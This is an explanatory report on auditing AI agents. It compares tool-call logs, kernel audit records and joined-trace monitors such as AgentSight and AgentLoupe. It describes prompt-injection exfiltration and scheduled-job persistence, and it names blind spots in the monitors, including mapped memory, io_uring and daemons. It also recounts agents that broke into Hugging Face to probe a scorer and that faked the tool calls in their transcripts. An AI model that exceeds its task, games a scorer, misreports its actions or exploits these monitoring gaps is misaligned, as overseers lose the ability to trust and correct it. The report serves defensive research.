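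The tool's output may fill some of the gaps in the gateway's record. Compilers and test programs often print a lot, and a gateway that keeps all the output may capture the name of a downloaded package. But the output contains only what the programs are written to print, so a program designed to hide a connection could leave it out.

### Narrow tools and shell tools

A narrow tool does one thing, with a separate argument for each choice. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a paper on testing how agents handle private data, describes a mail tool with separate fields for the recipient and the message. The server sets the sender's address, so the agent can't pretend to be someone else. A gateway's entry for this tool contains the recipient and message the agent chose, and the call's main effect is to send one email.

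The recipient may be a mailing list, in which case who receives the message depends on who has joined. But the investigator at least knows which list to examine, whereas with `make test` they may not know that the agent's command sent anything.

*AgentPrivArena* also divides its tools into those that find records, those that return their contents and those that send data somewhere. Each service has only one or two tools for sending. If the agent has no other way to reach the network, the log of those tools lists every attempt it made to send data out. A shell tool removes this advantage, because almost any command can connect to another machine.

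Adding a narrow tool to an agent that already has a shell doesn't help much either. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an agent could use the shell to write to a file after its file tool had refused the write. The file tool's log would therefore be an incomplete list of the files the agent changed. If the shell is built into the agent rather than offered through the gateway, the gateway has no entry for the write.

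Coding agents need shells because they have to run compilers, tests and other programs that nobody could list in advance. But an organization can give a narrow set of tools to an agent that only answers mail or updates customer records, and the gateway log will then be much closer to a record of what the agent did.

### What researchers have measured

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) compared two records of the coding agent Codex. One was the trajectory, Codex's own log of its reasoning, actions and results. The other consisted of Linux audit records and network traffic from Codex and every process it started. Like a gateway log, a trajectory is limited because its smallest unit is a single action.

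In one run, the agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. One action ran a short piece of code that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications, and the system records showed 35 connections to Crossref. Another action ran a script that failed because it lacked a software component. The trajectory contained the command and an error message. The system records also showed that the script hadn't contacted any other machine.

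The whole trajectory had 15 steps, while the system records for the same run show 109 program starts and 261 network connections. Comparing these counts would overstate how much the trajectory left out, because one step can name several commands and a program may open several connections for one lookup, as the 35 connections for seven titles suggest. Still, a reader of the trajectory couldn't have worked out how many connections there were or, for a script whose code wasn't shown, where they went.

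Bühler and colleagues describe their system records as complete, meaning that they include every program started, file accessed and host contacted. This seems too strong, because the records come from Linux audit, which can lose events under load. Their audit rules also leave out frequent calls on files that are already open, so the records may show that a program opened a file for writing but not whether it wrote anything.

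Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Agent-Warden* with Langfuse, which records model calls, tool calls and other events that developers choose to report. Their agent ran a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring program on the same machine later read the file.

Langfuse recorded the events inside the agent's software but not the new processes or the file operations, so it couldn't connect the monitoring program to the agent. Agent-Warden, which collects events in the kernel, recorded the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on two types of machine.

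The repeated runs show that Agent-Warden works reliably in this scenario, but Cui and colleagues designed the scenario and knew which events to expect. They note that Agent-Warden doesn't detect changes made through mapped memory or requests sent through io_uring. Langfuse can connect separate programs if developers modify each one to pass on a shared identifier, which isn't practical for every script an agent might write.

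Neither study measured completeness, the share of an agent's relevant effects that its tool-call log contains. Research on agents' records is still sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers by main subject and put only one under provenance and auditability. That one paper compares an agent's actions with its past behavior to detect attacks, which is a different problem from finding what the record lacks.

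To measure completeness, researchers would have to decide which effects count. Useful effects to count would be connections to outside machines, changes outside the project's directory and processes that keep running after the call ends. If researchers counted every file that a compiler opens, almost any gateway log would appear to miss nearly everything. After choosing the effects, they could run the same tasks with narrow tools and with a shell, and check how many of those effects a reader could identify from the gateway's entries alone.

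## What joined agent and system logs can show

A gateway's log and the kernel's audit trail might not show why an agent acted, even if together they covered every relevant effect. Agent logs can help because they contain the user's request and the model's text. Two people with different purposes can leave the same system-call trail, but their written requests will often differ.

### Request, reason, instruction and effect

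Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to build a project she downloaded. Following the project's instructions, the agent opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to upload payroll.txt to an outside server. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text from a page or file as an instruction. The agent writes that the build server needs a configuration file, then uploads payroll.txt.

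| What the investigator wants | Answer in this case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Build the project | The prompt sent to the model |
| Model's stated reason | The build server needs a configuration file | The model's response |
| Instruction that moved the model | The hidden text on the page | The model's input, where nothing marks it as the cause |
| Effect | An outside server receives payroll.txt | Records of the file access and the connection |

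An investigator with only the system-call trail might suspect Alice, because the agent ran under her login. Her request makes her a much less likely suspect. But a request doesn't show why she made it, since Alice could word a request to delete payroll.txt the same way for an innocent reason or a guilty one.

Confusing the user's request with the instruction the model acted on can also lead to the wrong repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change with experience, warns that operators may blame a user's instruction when untrusted data from a tool determined what the agent did, or retrain a model when the problem is in its stored memory.

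### How AgentSight joins the records

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, described a monitor that combines an agent's conversation with its model and the system activity that follows. It needs no changes to the agent:

1. Most agents encrypt their traffic with the model. AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library's read and write functions, where it can copy prompts before encryption and responses after decryption.
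2. Other probes record kernel events, such as new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.
3. A separate program links these events to the model's responses.
4. A second language model reads the combined trace, with instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns a written interpretation and a confidence score.

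The linking program in step 3 uses three clues. Process descent connects a command to the agent that started it. Timing connects an event to a response that preceded it within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Matching arguments connect a file name, web address or command in a response to the same text in a later system call.

In Alice's case, the model's response might contain a command to upload payroll.txt. If a descendant of the agent opened that file 150 milliseconds later, all three clues would link the event to the response, but they would not show which part of the model's input led to the response.

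AgentSight can copy only the text that passes between the agent and the model. If the model's provider keeps the detailed reasoning on its servers and returns a summary, AgentSight can copy only the summary.

### What the tests measured

Zheng and colleagues ran three programming tasks three times each with AgentSight and three times without it, using the coding agent Claude Code:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
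|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a software project | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The AgentSight paper describes the tool's overhead as less than 3%, which is true of the average but not of two of the three tasks. The differences are small enough that ordinary variation between runs could affect them. Even so, the overhead seems low enough to leave AgentSight running.

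AgentSight's ability to explain an agent's actions is harder to judge. In one test, the agent had to build a project whose instructions led to a page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of accounts and sent it to another server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

The smaller trace is easier to read, but its size doesn't show that its links are correct, and the same is true of provenance graphs. Zheng and colleagues knew that this trace contained an attack, and they did not report how often the second model flagged harmless work.

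In another case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments, and the second model correctly identified the repeated error. This was probably easier than finding a hidden motive, because each failed search returned an error message that AgentSight could copy.

These case studies show that the method can produce a useful explanation, but they don't measure how often it produces a wrong one. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so a malicious page could mislead both it and the agent.

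### Actions outside the monitor's view

Zheng and colleagues claim that kernel monitoring "ensures no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". The calls they name don't support such a broad claim. Their examples of calls that AgentSight monitors are openat2, which opens a file; connect, which contacts another machine; and execve, which starts a program.

AgentSight may record more calls than those listed, probably including openat, which most Linux programs use to open files. But records of opening files, making connections and starting programs wouldn't show whether a program changed a file after opening it, or whether it deleted or renamed one. Recording more calls would fill some of these gaps, but it would still miss writes through mapped memory and could miss requests queued through io_uring.

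AgentSight's filter discards events from processes that aren't descended from the agent. This keeps unrelated activity out of the trace, but it also leaves out effects that the agent caused indirectly, for example by asking a daemon to do something.

### Several agents at once

The time window works best when one agent receives a response and acts on it before anything else happens. Suppose two agents share a process. One receives a response at 0 milliseconds and the other at 200, and a new command starts at 300. Both responses fall within a 500-millisecond window, so either could have led to the command.

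Process descent doesn't help here, because every command comes from the same process. Matching arguments would help if only one response contained the command. If both responses contained `make test`, all three clues would fit both agents.

Such overlaps needn't be rare. Suppose six agents each receive a response every ten seconds, at unrelated times. For any given action, the chance that at least one of the other five agents received a response in the preceding 500 milliseconds is

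1 − (1 − 0.5/10)⁵ ≈ 23%.

With a 100-millisecond window, the figure is about 5%, but the shorter window would miss more actions that begin after a delay. A 48-second test run produces most of its effects long after either window has closed, so AgentSight must rely on process descent and matching arguments to link them.

Zheng and colleagues monitored six agents working together on software. The linked trace contained 3,153 events, and they concluded that agents had delayed each other by competing for locked files. They didn't report how many events AgentSight had linked to the right agent. A general conclusion about delays might hold even if some links were wrong, but an investigator trying to identify which agent deleted a file would need the link for that deletion to be right.

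### Labels that stay with files

Neither the time window nor process descent links a scheduled job to the agent that created it. Suppose an attacker tricks an agent into writing a script and scheduling it to run every hour, and the agent then exits. An hour later cron, the system service that runs scheduled jobs, starts the script. By then the half-second window has long passed, and cron isn't descended from the agent.

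Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, addressed this by attaching a label to the files and processes that an agent affects:

1. When the agent sends a new, independent prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives it a number and labels the thread that sent it.
2. Any process that the thread starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes the script and the schedule, AgentLoupe attaches the label to both inodes.
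4. When cron opens those files, it acquires the label and passes it to the process that runs the script.
5. If that process contacts another machine, the record of the connection includes the label.

An investigator can therefore start from the connection and find the conversation with the model that led to it. AgentLoupe did this for a staged attack, using 165 log entries from five exchanges with the model.

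In another test, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session read the file and, after an ordinary request from the user, ran the command in the instruction. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. This is useful evidence of which instruction led the agent to run the command, because the file contained that command and the label identified the session that wrote it.

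The labels can also create false links. Under the rules Bao and colleagues describe, cron keeps the label after opening the agent's schedule. If cron then starts an unrelated backup, the backup could inherit the label, which is another case of dependency explosion. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt, blocking some transfers between sessions and letting users set labels to expire. But an attacker could avoid an expiring label by waiting until it lapses.

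When agents run in parallel, the joined logs may still link a process to the wrong conversation. A thread that handles several conversations could start a process for one while carrying the label of another. Neither case study tested parallel agents.

Bao and colleagues call the links "definitive", but acknowledge that the rates of false and missed links "remain unquantified". They propose testing the labels on activity whose true causes are known, which seems the most useful next step.

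They measured the overhead by running each of three tasks five times. AgentLoupe increased completion time by 4.5% to 8.0%. In the same tests, AgentSight increased it by 1.7% to 4.5%, with an average of 2.9%, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues' result.

### Finding the instruction that mattered

A complete copy of the prompt contains all the text the model received, so the investigator at least has a list of possible influences on the response. But the model processes the user's request, earlier messages, files and web pages together, and any of them might affect its response. The problem is similar to that of the server whose reply could depend on every earlier request.

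*LMLineage* (2026) presents a tool that narrows the list of possible sources by comparing text. For each sentence the agent produces, the tool searches every input document for the passage closest in meaning and records its source with a confidence score. The tool runs alongside the agent and adds no calls to the model.

Comparing a model's wording with the documents it read can show where a fact or phrase probably came from. It is less suited to finding an instruction that the model followed without repeating. In Alice's case, the sentence about a configuration file might match the project's ordinary documentation better than the hidden text that caused the upload. Similar wording also doesn't prove influence, because a model can produce a common phrase without taking it from any particular document.

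A more direct test would be to run the model again with and without the hidden text, keeping Alice's request and all the project files the same. If the model uploaded payroll.txt in most runs with the text and in none without it, the text almost certainly influenced the upload. The investigator would need many runs, since a model can respond differently to the same input. They would also need the same model and a complete copy of its original input.

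### METR's account of motive

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined why they did it, among other things, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

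Their account relied mainly on records that a system-call trail would not contain in readable form:

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged | Requests, plans and shared findings | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts | Agents' stated reasons for joining the attack | The agents wrote it themselves |
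| Tool calls in the same transcripts | Commands the agents appeared to run | About 7% of transcripts contained some faked calls |

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that decided whether agents had passed their tests) rather than by stealing answers.

The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, based on the agents' reasoning. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

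These classifications are tentative, because the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had judged it.

Other evidence supports METR's conclusion. Many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the group had worked out how to produce the expected answers, so stolen answers would have been of limited use. The agents thought they also had to convince the scorer that they had obtained the answers in the permitted way.

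The agents were wrong about this, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the answers. An investigator with only system-call records might have looked for something the agents stood to gain and found very little. The agents' reasoning and messages showed the false belief that explained their behavior. This is a strong reason to keep agent logs, since system calls do not record what an agent believes.

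### Problems with the transcripts

METR also found that some transcripts showed one command while the machine ran another, because agents had learned to replace the process that handled their tool calls. This is analogous to a TOATTOU fault. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. Separate system records that the agents couldn't alter could have exposed the substitution.

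Joining the transcripts to such records would have been difficult because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and none for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the action times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Estimated times might be good enough to show how the incident developed over several days, but probably not to match an action to a response within half a second.

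The investigators also could not test possible motives by changing the main model's input and running it again, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to say clearly that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific instance of the model lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out. AgentSight's second model could make similar mistakes, and a confidence score wouldn't necessarily reveal them.

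### The agent as a witness

The reasoning in an agent's log is partly the agent's own testimony, but it can still be useful evidence. Investigators check a human witness's testimony against what the witness did and what others say. Similarly, METR could compare an agent's reasoning with its messages, its tool calls and the reasoning of hundreds of other agents.

Reasoning that an agent writes before an action may have helped produce it, but an explanation written afterwards, in answer to a user's question, may be only a plausible account. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that such an answer can be fluent without naming the document, memory or tool result that shaped the behavior.

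Some of the reasoning METR quoted is credible because it was unflattering to the agents. They wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task and then continued with it. They were very interested in altering the commands in their transcripts but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. One suggested that its thoughts might not be logged. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning might have been less candid.

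Investigators can't count on later models to reveal as much in their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information there. However, the evidence that it can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to try.
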